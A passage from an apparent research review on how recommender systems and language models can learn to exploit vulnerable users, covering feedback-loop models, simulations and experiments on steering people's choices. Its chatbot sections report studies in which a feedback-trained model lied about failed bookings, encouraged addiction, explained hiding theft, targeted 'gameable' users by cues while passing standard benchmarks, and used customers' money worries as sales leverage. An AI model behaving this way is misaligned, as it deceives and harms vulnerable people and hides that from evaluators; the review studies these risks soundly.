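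Noise also affects small groups more than large ones. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) analyses a system that gets one noisy signal about each person and picks whichever of two kinds of content that person is more likely to prefer. If the noise is symmetric between the two groups, the minority content's share of recommendations never exceeds the minority's share of the population, and is usually smaller. Suppose one person in ten belongs to the minority, and the standard deviation of the noise is half the distance between the two groups' typical signals. In Haupt's model, the system recommends the preferred content to 46% of the minority, compared with 98% of the majority. Minority content makes up only 6% of recommendations.

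If the minority differs in having a weakness, these errors protect them. But when the noise is asymmetric, minority content can get anything from nothing to twice the minority's share. For example, if everyone with a gambling problem lingers on a certain clip, and an equal number of other people do too, the system might send gambling content to both groups. Haupt also assumes that the system is benevolent and that the two kinds of error are equally bad. But a feed that gains four minutes from a right guess and loses ten seconds from a wrong one gains time on average whenever the chance of being right exceeds 4%, so it might show the content to everyone.

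### Similar clicks, different consequences

Even a perfect match on past behaviour doesn't guarantee that two people will react the same way to something new. An analyst who studies odds for a living and a gambler who has relapsed after a year without a bet might both watch the same clips about betting odds to the end every night. Their rows in the table are identical, so a model that uses only the table makes the same predictions for both. Those predictions may be right about the next ten clips, but they can't show that, when offered a free bet, the analyst will just note the terms while the gambler will open an account.

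Software that also records deposits would soon distinguish the gambler from the analyst, but its records still wouldn't show that the gambler had deposited the rent money. This matters most to anyone trying to protect the gambler, because blocking betting clips for everyone with this history would also block them for the analyst, and counting people with this history would overstate how many are in trouble.

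Predicting a response is also different from predicting the effect of an intervention, which is the difference between what someone does with it and what they would have done without it. *Causal Ordering Without Effect Estimation* (2022) distinguishes "lost causes", who won't act even if nudged, from "sure things", who would act anyway. A model that predicts who will bet ranks the sure things highest, although a free bet has little effect on what they do.

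*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) reports a field experiment that nudged over 53,000 college students to renew their financial aid early. In one year, nudging everyone raised early filing by 6.4 percentage points from a baseline of 37%. Targeting students least likely to renew was detrimental, while targeting those with intermediate chances worked best. Nudging half of the students under the preferred policy would have achieved about 75% of the benefit of nudging everyone.

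If exploits work the same way, a free bet may most affect people who are wavering, such as someone trying to stay away from gambling, and have less effect on the heaviest gamblers. This is a guess based on a very different setting. An engagement target rewards a platform equally for a bet it caused and one that would have happened anyway, so heavy betting among vulnerable users isn't enough to show that the feed caused it.

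### What the logs leave out

A platform's logs are a biased sample because neither the software nor the users pick items at random, so even predicting responses is harder than it looks. In a toy example from *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016), horror fans would give every horror film five stars and every romance one star, while romance fans would do the opposite. But people mostly rate films they like, so one-star ratings are rare in the data, and a model can be badly wrong about disliked films and still seem accurate. In one test, a model that mistook many one-star ratings for five-star ones appeared far more accurate than a model that did the same with four-star ratings, even though the first model's true error was about four times as large.

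Schnabel and colleagues treat a recommendation like a drug in a medical study. They weight each response by one divided by its propensity, the probability that it would appear in the data, so a rating with one chance in 50 of appearing counts 50 times. They tested this on Yahoo song ratings, for which 5,400 users had also rated ten randomly chosen songs each. The weights cut the mean squared error on those random songs from 1.891 to 0.989. In a simulated coat shop with 290 participants, the error fell less, from 1.202 to 1.093.

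The method requires every user to have some chance of responding to every item. If a feed never shows betting clips to people who watch gardening videos, weighting can't be used to estimate how those people would respond to them. Weighting also doesn't solve the problem of the analyst and the gambler, because it corrects for which responses are missing but adds no information about what a response means.

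### When other people's responses identify one person's

*Synthetic Interventions* (Agarwal, Shah and Shen, 2020) sets out conditions under which other people's responses to something new can be used to predict how one person would respond to it. The method uses donors, people who have already received the intervention and whose ordinary behaviour is on record. It finds weights that reproduce the target person's ordinary behaviour from the donors', then applies those weights to the donors' responses to the intervention. Suppose a newcomer's viewing equals 0.6 times Anna's plus 0.4 times Ben's. If Anna staked £50 after getting a free bet and Ben staked £10, the estimate for the newcomer is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10 = £34.

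The underlying model is again a product of embeddings:

*expected response = u(t, d) · v*

Here *v* represents the person, and *u* represents the occasion *t* and the intervention *d*. Agarwal and colleagues assume that *v* stays the same under every intervention and that who gets the intervention depends only on the factors in the model. A bad day that isn't in the model would break the second assumption if it made someone more likely both to get the offer and to accept it.

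The donors must also be varied enough for some combination of their embeddings to equal the target's. Even a grey-sheep user can meet this condition, since the combination needn't resemble any single donor. Finally, the donors' ordinary behaviour must contain every pattern found in their responses to the intervention. In the case of the analyst and the gambler, if the trait that determines who accepts a free bet has no effect on viewing, weights that reproduce viewing perfectly can still mispredict betting. Agarwal and colleagues provide a statistical test for patterns in the donors' responses that were absent from their ordinary behaviour.

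The assumption that *v* never changes is doubtful for exploits that work by changing a person's state, such as by keeping a gambler playing until exhaustion. *Causal Inference Using Factor Models* (2026) has a more flexible model in which a unit's embedding can differ between treatments. But if a person's embedding can change freely, their ordinary behaviour is no longer enough to predict their response to an exploit.

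Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on an online company's trial of 10%, 30% and 50% discounts. The company observed 25 groups of customers for eight days with no discount and with each of the three discounts, making 100 small experiments. The method used half of these to predict the other half. Its median squared error was 98% to 99% lower than that of a simple average over the groups that had received the same discount. It did less well on Covid deaths in 27 countries, where it reduced the error by 46%, 80% and 8% for low, moderate and severe restrictions on movement.

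The customer groups had about 10,000 members each, so individual quirks and chance variation mostly averaged out. A single customer's data would be much noisier. One term in the method's error bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of ordinary observations, so halving that term takes sixteen times as many observations.

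## Simulated users and offline tests

The theorems about types of user treat tastes as fixed, so the software only has to discover them. On a real platform, recommendations influence what people watch, which becomes the data for the next recommendations. People's tastes may also change. Outsiders can't rerun this loop on the same people with a different algorithm, so researchers have simulated it with artificial users.

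### A feedback loop that never settles

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, modelled a matrix-factorization recommender whose users grow slightly fonder of what they already like. Three of the four researchers worked at Facebook. Each item's embedding *x* stays fixed, while the user's embedding *u* changes after every response. An item's score is *s* = *u*·*x*, and the predicted probability of a like is σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*s*)). The recommender picks each item with probability proportional to exp(β*s*), so when β is large, it nearly always picks items with the highest scores.

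The user's real probability of liking an item is always slightly more extreme than the prediction:

*P(like) = σ(s) + γ · a(s) · r(s)*

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how easily the user is swayed. The drift function *r(s)* = 2.33 · *s* · exp(−*s*²) has the same sign as the score and fades once the user has a firm opinion. The factor *a(s)* is the distance from the prediction to 1 for positive scores, or to 0 for negative ones, which keeps the result between 0 and 1.

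For a user with γ = 0.2 and a video with a score of 0.5, the model predicts a 62% chance of a like, but the real chance is 69%, so the software raises the score. By the time its prediction reaches 69%, the real chance has risen to 75%, and the software has to raise the score again.

A fixed point would be an embedding at which these corrections average out to zero. To see why the process never settles at one, write the expected update as

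*u′ = u + Σ cₓ (u·x) x*

where the sum runs over all items. Each *cₓ* is positive, because the gap between the real chance and the prediction has the same sign as the score. Taking the dot product of both sides with *u* gives

*u·u′ = ‖u‖² + Σ cₓ (u·x)²*

If the items vary in every dimension, at least one *u*·*x* is nonzero, so the last sum is positive and *u′* is longer than *u*. The only fixed point is *u* = 0, where the model predicts 50% for everything, and even a tiny departure from it grows.

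The proof works for any γ above zero, but it relies on a stronger assumption than that suggests. The user's taste must depend on the software's latest prediction, so that it shifts again each time the software catches up. If someone's taste drifted a short way and then stopped, the software could catch up and the updates would end. Kalimeris and colleagues do not establish how fast the embedding grows or which other kinds of user would produce the same result.

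One of their simulated cases is close to a shared exploit. Among 100,000 artificial items, 1% were "problematic", and the simulated users began with some affinity for them. The probability of recommending problematic items kept rising, even when they made up only 0.1% of the catalogue. This happened because ordinary items that resembled the problematic ones attracted the same users and moved those users' embeddings toward the problematic items. Removing most of the harmful material from a platform may therefore do little for the people most drawn to it. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), a summary for general readers, makes the same point about even a slight initial preference.

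One remedy is to update the user's embedding more slowly, which kept recommendations more varied in the simulations. Facebook couldn't easily change the learning rate of a live system, so it tested a cruder form of protective re-ranking. The researchers picked users for whom borderline nudity made up more than a quarter of the videos they were shown over a week, and multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. The test ran for three weeks with 37,000 users in each group. The treated users saw progressively less of this material, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%, so the original feed evidently wasn't maximizing their engagement. Because the test measured exposure and interactions, it doesn't show that anyone's taste had drifted.

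Feedback loops also narrowed what people saw in other simulations, but what remained differed. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), each person's consumption became less varied over time under every recommender tested, whatever share of recommendations people followed. In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), popular items took up a growing share of recommendations, and the majority's taste came to dominate the minority's. That would tend to make items that exploit a rare weakness less likely to be recommended. Kalimeris and colleagues couldn't have seen this, because their item embeddings never change and one group's clicks can't alter another group's feed.

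### Predicting how a feed would change people

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to learn from a platform's logs how users' preferences drift, instead of assuming a form of drift. They wanted to predict, before a company released a new recommendation policy (the rule that picks what to show next), how that policy would change users.

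The logs record the lists each user saw and the items they chose. A neural network reads this history and estimates the user's current preferences. A formula converts those preferences into a prediction of the next choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match the real choices. To try out a new policy, the researchers let it pick a list, use the network to simulate a choice, add that choice to the history and repeat. They use many of these runs to forecast how the policy would change people's preferences.

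Somebody still has to decide which changes are bad. An earlier abstract of the work, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), proposed the idea of a "safe policy", which avoids the question by defining a trust region, a set of changes believed to be harmless. The 2022 paper uses two reference points for this region. One is the person's initial preferences, and the other is the preferences the person would develop if the recommendations were random, as a rough stand-in for having no recommender at all. The distance from either is

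*D = Σ E[x·u − x·u_safe]*

where *x* is the item chosen at each step, *u* the preferences the person has developed under the policy, and *u_safe* the reference preferences. If a feed's choices delight the person it has produced but would have bored the person who first signed up, *D* is large.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose tastes were directions on a circle. The users started near 130° and tended to adopt preferences that the feed made easy to satisfy. They also chose more predictably in some directions than in others, so the software could gain by shifting their tastes. The table shows the total engagement over each simulated history, judged by three sets of preferences. A short-sighted policy maximises the next response, while a long-horizon one uses reinforcement learning to maximise the total. The penalized versions are also rewarded for suiting the two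 reference preferences.

| Policy | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalized long-horizon policy got the most engagement by changing users so much that they chose things their former selves would have found worthless. The short-sighted policy changed users in the same way, but less, so a company can't avoid the problem just by using a short-sighted policy. The penalty worked, but it cut the long-horizon policy's engagement by 30%, which few companies would accept unless forced to.

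These figures come from training and scoring with full knowledge of how the simulated users change, which no company has. When the researchers trained the policies on the network's forecasts instead, the penalized one did almost as well. The forecasts overestimated the unpenalized policy's combined score, at 7.17 instead of the true 3.36, but even by those forecasts it scored far below the penalized one. Carroll and colleagues say they designed the setting so that manipulation would be rewarded, and that real users probably change in more complicated ways.

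The method can also miss exploitation of weaknesses that people have when they join, because it flags changes in what they want. If a man already bets more than he can afford when he joins, his initial preferences include betting, and the method would count a feed as safe if it left them unchanged.

### Users who choose for themselves

Studies with automated accounts found that YouTube's recommendations led towards extreme videos, but real users' browsing records suggested that recommendations weren't the main route to them. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) built a small model in which both findings hold.

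The simulation has 600 users and 600 items divided into five political topics, from Far Left to Far Right. Each user assigns a fixed utility to each topic, and the extreme topics appeal strongly to only a few users. The recommender is a nearest-neighbour system that offers 20 items based on the ten most similar users. Once the table holds about 60 choices per user, the researchers erase one user's row, put a single item in it and record what happens next.

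In the first simulation, the user picks at random from the recommendations. Extreme items become more common whatever item the user starts with. For someone who starts with one Far Right item, they rise from about 13% of recommendations to about 17% by the twentieth step. Far Right items make up 12.5% of the catalogue, so even following the recommendations blindly has a fairly mild effect here.

In the second simulation, the user picks items with probabilities proportional to their utility. Users who start in the centre now rarely see or choose extreme items. Even users who start at the extremes choose extreme items less often than they would from the whole catalogue, so the recommender "deamplifies" this content, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues define the term. The calculation doesn't depend on politics, and they expect the same result for any niche subject, such as Japanese carpentry.

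This is good evidence against assuming that a feed will lead indifferent people to niche material, but it is much weaker evidence about people with a vulnerability. Utility in the model means only the tendency to choose something, so betting clips would have high utility for a compulsive gambler. "Deamplified" means that the gambler watches fewer of them than he would pick from a full catalogue, which could still be far too many. The model also keeps preferences fixed, while Kalimeris and colleagues assume that every exposure reinforces them. Whether niche content spreads therefore depends on how selective people are and how much exposure changes their preferences.

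### Ratings joined to content warnings

An offline test uses records of real users' tastes instead of simulated ones. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues, 2025) presents two datasets that link people's ratings or likes to content warnings. One combines 22.9 million MovieLens ratings from 162,541 users with 137 kinds of warning from Does the Dog Die?, a site where visitors vote on whether a film contains things like blood, addiction or the death of a parent. The other has 45.9 million likes from 1.3 million users of the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own, with 36 kinds of warning.

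The researchers trained matrix factorization on the ratings or likes alone and generated 100 recommendations for each of 1,000 random users. For each warning, they divided the share of recommended works that carried it by the share in the user's history, so a ratio above one means amplification. For MovieLens, the history included only each user's highest-rated films. On both datasets, matrix factorization amplified warnings less on average than recommending popular works or picking at random, and its recommendations contained fewer warnings than the works users had liked.

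This counts against the idea that personalization by itself pushes people towards disturbing material, but the recommenders were inaccurate. Only about two in 1,000 films in the personalized top ten were ones the user had rated highly in the held-back test data. On the fan-fiction data, the figure was about four in 10,000, slightly worse than for a list of popular works. Users may have liked other recommendations that they never rated, but we can't infer from systems this inaccurate what an accurate one would do.

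An average over all users could also hide a large effect on a few, as with the Netflix errors. If 2% of users had a weakness, the sample of 1,000 would contain only about 20 of them. The data also don't record which warnings a person wants to avoid, so a horror fan who gets more bloody films counts the same as someone in recovery who gets more films about addiction. The test stops after one set of recommendations, so it can't detect a feedback loop.

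### Chatbots that learned whom to mislead

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) come closest to simulating the transfer of an exploit from some users to others. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained chatbot model from Meta, to get a thumbs-up from simulated users.

Another language model played each user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. In every round, the conversations in the top sixteenth counted as thumbs-up and those in the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training made replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely, and the process then started again with new conversations. The researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. They had about 128,000 different openings for conversations, in four environments:

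- In *therapy-talk*, users describe a problem such as gambling, drinking or theft, and those who want encouragement to continue reward the chatbot for giving it.
- In *booking-assistance*, the booking tool always fails, but users can't see this and tend to rate the chatbot badly if it mentions an error.
- In *action-advice*, users ask whether to try something harmful for the first time. Those who go ahead have a good experience at first, which raises their later ratings.
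- In *political-questions*, users reveal their opinions and reward agreement.

When every user rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. It claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful actions and agreed with extreme political views. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets asks whether to take medication from work and sell it. The trained model calls the plan clever and explains how to keep the theft from showing in the stock records.

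But most people who seek help for an addiction don't want encouragement to continue it. The researchers therefore divided therapy-talk users into a "gameable" group, who could be led to give harmful replies good ratings, and a group who rated such replies badly. Each conversation began with background notes like those a chatbot might keep from earlier sessions. The notes implied that gameable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful replies while behaving properly with nearly everyone else.

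The small percentage matters less because the model can distinguish between the groups. Encouraging every gambler would please 2% of users and annoy the other 98%, but a usable cue lets the model please the 2% without lowering its ratings from the rest.

### What the model used as a cue

Since "gullible" almost describes someone who would reward manipulation, Williams and colleagues ran further tests with other cues, in which half of the users were gameable. In one test, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to treat red as a sign that harmful replies would be rewarded. It learned this cue faster than it had learned from descriptions of gullibility, perhaps because a safety-trained model is more careful with people it has been told are gullible.

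Another test had no notes and drew both groups' opening messages from the same pool, so the model could distinguish users only by how they responded during the conversation. It gave harmful replies to 75% of gameable users and, mistakenly, to 20% of the others. The researchers expect the error rate to depend on how common gameable users are, because when they are rare, a harmful reply to a user the model can't classify is less likely to be rewarded.

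The colour test shows the same kind of transfer as collaborative filtering. Red has no connection with addiction, but it predicts which reply will get a good rating, just as a latent factor can predict ratings without having a label. All users share the same network, with no table of users and items and no separate embedding for each person. Feedback from earlier users changes how the network responds to certain descriptions or ways of talking, so a newcomer who matches the pattern gets the behaviour that worked on the others, even without having rated anything. The researchers never repeated an opening during training, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising individuals. What it learned also carried over to kinds of problem left out of training.

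A chatbot trained on feedback from paid raters is mostly limited to universal exploits, because it usually has no information about the person judging its answer. Users reveal things about themselves, which makes exploits shared by similar users possible. Williams and colleagues suggest that training a separate add-on to the model for each user would make exploitation worse, but they didn't test this. Such a test could look for exploits specific to one person, though each user would have to supply many more ratings.

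### Safeguards and standard tests

The researchers tried to prevent the behaviour by adding examples of safe conduct to the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in therapy-talk fell only a little. Filtering out harmful conversations with a second model often helped more, but in booking-assistance the chatbot switched from lying about bookings to discouraging users from making them, for instance by asking whether they were sure about travelling in such weather.

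Standard benchmarks would have missed the problem because they don't contain the cues that trigger the harmful replies. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original on tests of toxicity and of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Adding safety data improved some scores but left the harmful behaviour largely in place.

When the researchers asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case it recommended methamphetamine to a restaurant owner, reasoning that he depended on its guidance and needed his beliefs validated. A film recommender cannot describe a user's weakness in words. But the written reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply, so it is weak evidence of a plan to manipulate.

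### Later tests on other models

Williams and colleagues got similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens later trained 11 older open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on versions of three of the environments. Half the users were gameable, and the researchers measured how much more harmful the replies to this half became.

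In therapy-talk, larger models exploited gameable users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. In action-advice and political-questions, larger models exploited them more, with correlations of +0.81 and +0.72. The therapy notes describe the person's weakness explicitly and present the chatbot as a professional helper. In the other two environments, the model has to infer from a person's writing how much they want approval or how fixed their opinions are. Further tests traced the reversal to differences like these. A larger model may be more cautious when a weakness is obvious and better at exploiting one it has to infer, which fits how quickly the smaller model learned the colour cue.

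The training method matters too. Williams and colleagues trained on the best and worst conversations from a large pool, so a rare harmful reply could enter the training data if it scored well. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, which mostly reinforces what a model already tends to say. Existing safe habits protected models more under this method. Most safety benchmarks didn't predict which models would become exploitative, although sycophancy scores did in the action-advice setting.

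Harm may also spread beyond the users who reward it. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained assistants on the assistants' conversations with simulated users, some of whom had biased views and gave biased feedback. A population with 10% biased users was enough to make an assistant less honest. Everyone could end up with that less honest assistant, which a general test should detect more easily than a model that misleads only the 2%.

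Some models need no feedback to target a user's weakness. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models a hidden sales goal and collected 619,600 replies to simulated customers. In one scenario, an airline customer can choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the assistant recommends the refund every time. When told to promote the voucher, the assistant uses the customer's remark that money is tight as a reason to take the voucher.

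To check whether the models were targeting the weakness, Jiang and colleagues paired each such message with one that said the opposite, for example that money was no problem. Across nine open models, the sales goal made replies more likely to use the customer's situation as leverage. This increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers short of money than for their counterparts, and 6.7 points larger for anxious customers than for theirs. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were exploited slightly less than those who said they knew a lot, and having nobody to talk to made no difference. Twelve of the 15 models used distress or money trouble as leverage, but OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol almost never pursued the hidden goal.

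Here the model already contained information about what might work on a worried or poor customer, presumably from text written by and about other people. One sentence from a stranger was enough for the model to use it. A business could target customers this way without keeping any records of them.

### What the simulated user can't supply

Simulation can show that an incentive and a mechanism are enough to produce an effect. Rewarding good ratings led Williams and colleagues' chatbot to look for vulnerable people, though they hadn't told it to. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues describe their model as something like an existence proof, since one plausible set of assumptions can produce both of the findings they wanted to reconcile.

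These simulations can't establish how common or strong the effect is in people, because their results depend on assumptions that the researchers had to choose. Kalimeris and colleagues chose how easily a user is swayed, and Williams and colleagues chose both the share of gameable users and the cue that identifies them. Real gamblers might not reward a chatbot for encouraging them, or might write so much like other people that no cue is reliable. Simulated users also can't lose money, so a good rating has to serve as a proxy for harm.

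A manipulative reply may not change what people believe or do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on people in the United States, Britain and India. It measures separately how often a model uses manipulative techniques and whether people's beliefs and behaviour change. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of 10,101 people in which a model's tendency to manipulate did not reliably predict its success.

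## Experiments on people

Simulated users respond as researchers program them to, so experiments on people are needed to find out whether a model of some people's behaviour can be used to steer others. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) describe three such experiments in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. In each, they fitted a neural network to the choices of several hundred people, trained a second network to exploit the first, and then tested the second network on people who had contributed no data.

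### Steering 157 new people

The first task is a game of 100 trials. On each trial the player picks the left or right square and sees either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each choice, a program secretly decides which squares will pay if picked. It tries to get the player to pick one square, the target, as often as possible. Paying only for the target would make this easy, so the program must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session. A player who ignored the rewards would pick the target about half the time.

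The researchers first trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of past events from one step to the next, to predict the choices of 484 people who had played the game without an adversary. The summary is a list of numbers *x*, which the network updates after every trial:

*xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁)*

Here *a* is the player's last choice and *r* is the reward it brought. A final layer of the network turns *xₜ* into a probability for each square. After training, the function *f* and the final layer stay fixed, and only *x* changes. For this game, Dezfouli and colleagues found that predictions were best when *x* consisted of ten numbers.

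The second network, the adversary, learned by playing against simulated players that the first network generated. It trained for up to 900,000 steps, which would have been impractical with people.

When a new person plays, the first network receives that person's real choices and rewards instead of generating choices, and uses them to update the ten numbers. Before each trial, the adversary takes as input those numbers, the predicted probability of each choice, the trial number and the count of rewards already assigned. It then puts a reward on the left square, the right square, both or neither. Every new player starts with the same ten numbers, which begin to differ between players as they make more choices.

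This resembles fold-in, since what the network learned from earlier people stays fixed while a few numbers adapt to the newcomer. But a conventional embedding represents fairly stable tastes, while these ten numbers reflect both habits, such as a tendency to alternate between squares, and passing states, such as having just lost three times in a row.

The adversary got 157 new players to pick the target on 70% of trials. Simulations show how it did this. It began by rewarding the target repeatedly, then only now and then, which kept the player there and saved rewards for later. Once the player had settled on the target, the adversary assigned the rewards it had to give the other square to trials when the player was unlikely to pick that square. If the player strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often. One simulated player tended to return to the target right after trying the other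 square and getting no reward, so the adversary put a reward on the other square just after each such try.

The adversary had reached 76% against simulated players, so it was less effective against real ones. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups of people may have differed. They also tested adversaries trained on the wrong kind of learner, using Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's reward. An adversary trained on Q-learning got only 58% against the model of people, and the one trained on people got 55% against Q-learning. The method therefore needed data about how people learn. But nearly everyone may learn from rewards in much the same way, so the result isn't necessarily a shared exploit.

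### How much tracking the individual adds

The second experiment used a go/no-go task, in which people press a key whenever they see a common symbol, such as an orange circle, and hold back when they see a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The common symbol appeared on 90% of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols. It received no information about the player, and its inputs were the trial number and how many of each symbol it had used.

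Dezfouli and colleagues trained the model on 770 people and tested the adversary on 139 others, who made an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the symbols in random order. The adversary moved the rare symbols towards the end, when people are more likely to slip, but not so close together that players would become alert. This strategy needs no knowledge of the person, so it is a universal exploit, though a weak one. An average increase of about two errors doesn't show that nearly everyone made more.

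The tasks in these two experiments have almost nothing in common, so the results don't show that tracking people makes an adversary much stronger. Dezfouli and colleagues never ran both kinds of adversary on the same task. Other researchers have come closer to measuring the difference, using the game with two squares.

The game comes from a competition for programs that steer people's choices, which Dan and Loewenstein announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). Contestants could submit a fixed schedule, which assigns the same rewards on the same trials to every player, or a program that reacts to each player's choices. A fixed schedule ignores differences between people and the randomness in each person's choices. In the organisers' simulations with a Q-learning player, the best fixed schedule they found got 64% and a reactive one got 70%. When they designed the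 schedules for a different model of choice, the figures fell to 53% and 52%, so reacting to the player didn't help without a good model.

The organisers then tested the entries on 3,521 people. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the winner, the team's own reactive program, which averaged 69.8%. The paper's comparisons imply that the leading fixed schedule scored about 65%. *Behind RaCaS*, the team's informal account, reports roughly 64% for their own best fixed schedule. Chance is 50%, so a schedule that was the same for everyone achieved about 15 of the winner's 20 points above chance.

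The remaining five points do not cleanly measure the value of tracking people, because the winning program also used a different idea, that people like to feel they have worked out a pattern. At first it rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, and it broke off the pattern whenever the player tried the other square. The rule was the same for everyone and used no model fitted to other players. The program did about as well as Dezfouli and colleagues' neural networks, though on different participants, so in this game, data from 484 people may be no more useful than a good guess about psychology.

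Being steered cost players a little money. Among those who faced the winning program, players who still divided their choices fairly evenly won 28 rewards on average, while the rest won 24.6, a difference worth about three cents.

### Building trust and then using it

Dezfouli and colleagues' third experiment is more like a real swindle. An investor receives 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and can send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples whatever is sent, and the trustee decides how much to send back. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee, repaying 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% each time. The researchers had fitted the model to 232 people whose trustee repaid at random. These people generally invested more after a generous repayment.

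One adversary was designed to earn as much as possible and played against 209 new people. It started with high repayments, cut them sharply once the investor trusted it, and repaid nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it returned up to 75% to encourage them to invest more. It earned significantly more than a trustee repaying at random. Online bookmakers' welcome bonuses seem to work in a similar way.

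A second adversary, tested on 155 people, was designed to leave both sides with equal earnings, and it reduced the gap between them. Like the first, it built trust early, but it then repaid in proportion to what the investor sent. Both adversaries used the same model of investors and differed only in their rewards.

In all three experiments, the players were people doing small paid jobs online. The results show that a model of strangers can steer a newcomer within minutes, with no information about the newcomer except their choices. Because the researchers didn't look for people with a particular weakness, the results don't show whether the same approach would find the one person in fifty who cannot stop playing.

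### Stop-smoking messages chosen by other smokers

Medical researchers have tried using collaborative filtering to help people with an addiction. In *Impact of a Collective Intelligence Tailored Messaging System on Smoking Cessation*, Sadasivam, Borglund and colleagues (2016) built PERSPeCT, a recommender that picked motivational emails for smokers from a set of 261, some written by experts and some by current or former smokers.

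The model is a Bayesian form of matrix factorization, which gives each user and each message a probability distribution over embeddings instead of a single embedding. The researchers trained it on 16,920 ratings from 846 current and former smokers, who each rated 20 messages from 1 to 5 on whether the message influenced them to quit.

The researchers tested fold-in offline. They trained the model on some users, then gave it 5, 10 or 16 ratings from each of the others and had it predict four more. Bayesian matrix factorization had a small but statistically significant advantage over the alternatives, including nearest neighbours. Adding descriptions of the messages and data on how earlier smokers had used a website didn't improve on the ratings alone, so the researchers left them out. The model therefore learned what would influence a smoker without a theory of why people smoke.

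In the trial, 74 smokers got a daily message picked by PERSPeCT, and 46 got one picked by an older system that used fixed rules based on readiness to quit. A previous trial had shown that the older system helped people stop smoking. PERSPeCT also chose only from messages that suited the smoker's readiness, so the two systems differed mainly in whether learned ratings guided the choice among those messages.

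Smokers rated PERSPeCT's messages as influential on more days, 73% against 44%. The abstract gives the counts as 23 and 14 days out of 30, which are 77% and 47%, but the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion. A bigger problem is that a day counted as influential if the group's average rating was at least 4, which makes a small difference look large. Over the first 12 days, the averages were 4.10 and 3.86, just either side of the threshold. The analysis also treated the daily averages as independent observations, although they all came from the same 120 people.

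A system that learns about each person should pull further ahead as ratings come in, but PERSPeCT's advantage was largest at the start, when it had the least data about its users. The gap later shrank to 4.05 against 3.98, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = .12). One explanation is that PERSPeCT started with messages that smokers in general had rated highly, which is an item effect in the factor model. The trial had no third group receiving the messages with the highest average ratings, which would have tested this, so it can't show how much of even the small gain came from personalization.

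The ratings did not lead to a clear change in behaviour either. Among those who completed the final survey, 36% of the PERSPeCT group had stopped smoking for at least a day in an attempt to quit, compared with 32% of the others (P = .70). The groups had 55 and 34 people, respectively, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from a 16-point disadvantage to a 24-point advantage for PERSPeCT. The trial is therefore weak evidence either way on whether personalization changes behaviour.

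### Later studies of PERSPeCT

In *Comparison of a Collective Intelligence Tailored Messaging System on Smoking Cessation*, Faro, Nagawa and colleagues (2020) gave PERSPeCT to 55 African American smokers, because more than nine in ten participants in the first trial had been white. The African American smokers rated the messages 4.27 on average, and 59% of those who answered the final survey had stopped smoking for at least a day. Among 64 white smokers who had used PERSPeCT earlier, the average rating was 4.10 and 38% had stopped. Over the month, ratings rose among the African American smokers and fell among the white smokers.

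This result is an encouraging sign that a model can carry over to people researchers often fail to reach. But Faro and colleagues recruited the two groups in different ways, more than two years apart, and everyone used the same system. The African American smokers might have been more motivated, or might have rated any messages higher. To credit the recommender, researchers would need to compare them with African American smokers who got messages from the older system.

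Chen, Houston and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the use of a recommender system for selecting optimal messages*, followed 731 smokers who received a message every three days for six months. There was no control group. The smokers were not paid to rate messages, and 38% never rated any. Those who rated more were more likely to report having quit at six months (27% of the most active group, compared with 12.5% of those who never rated).

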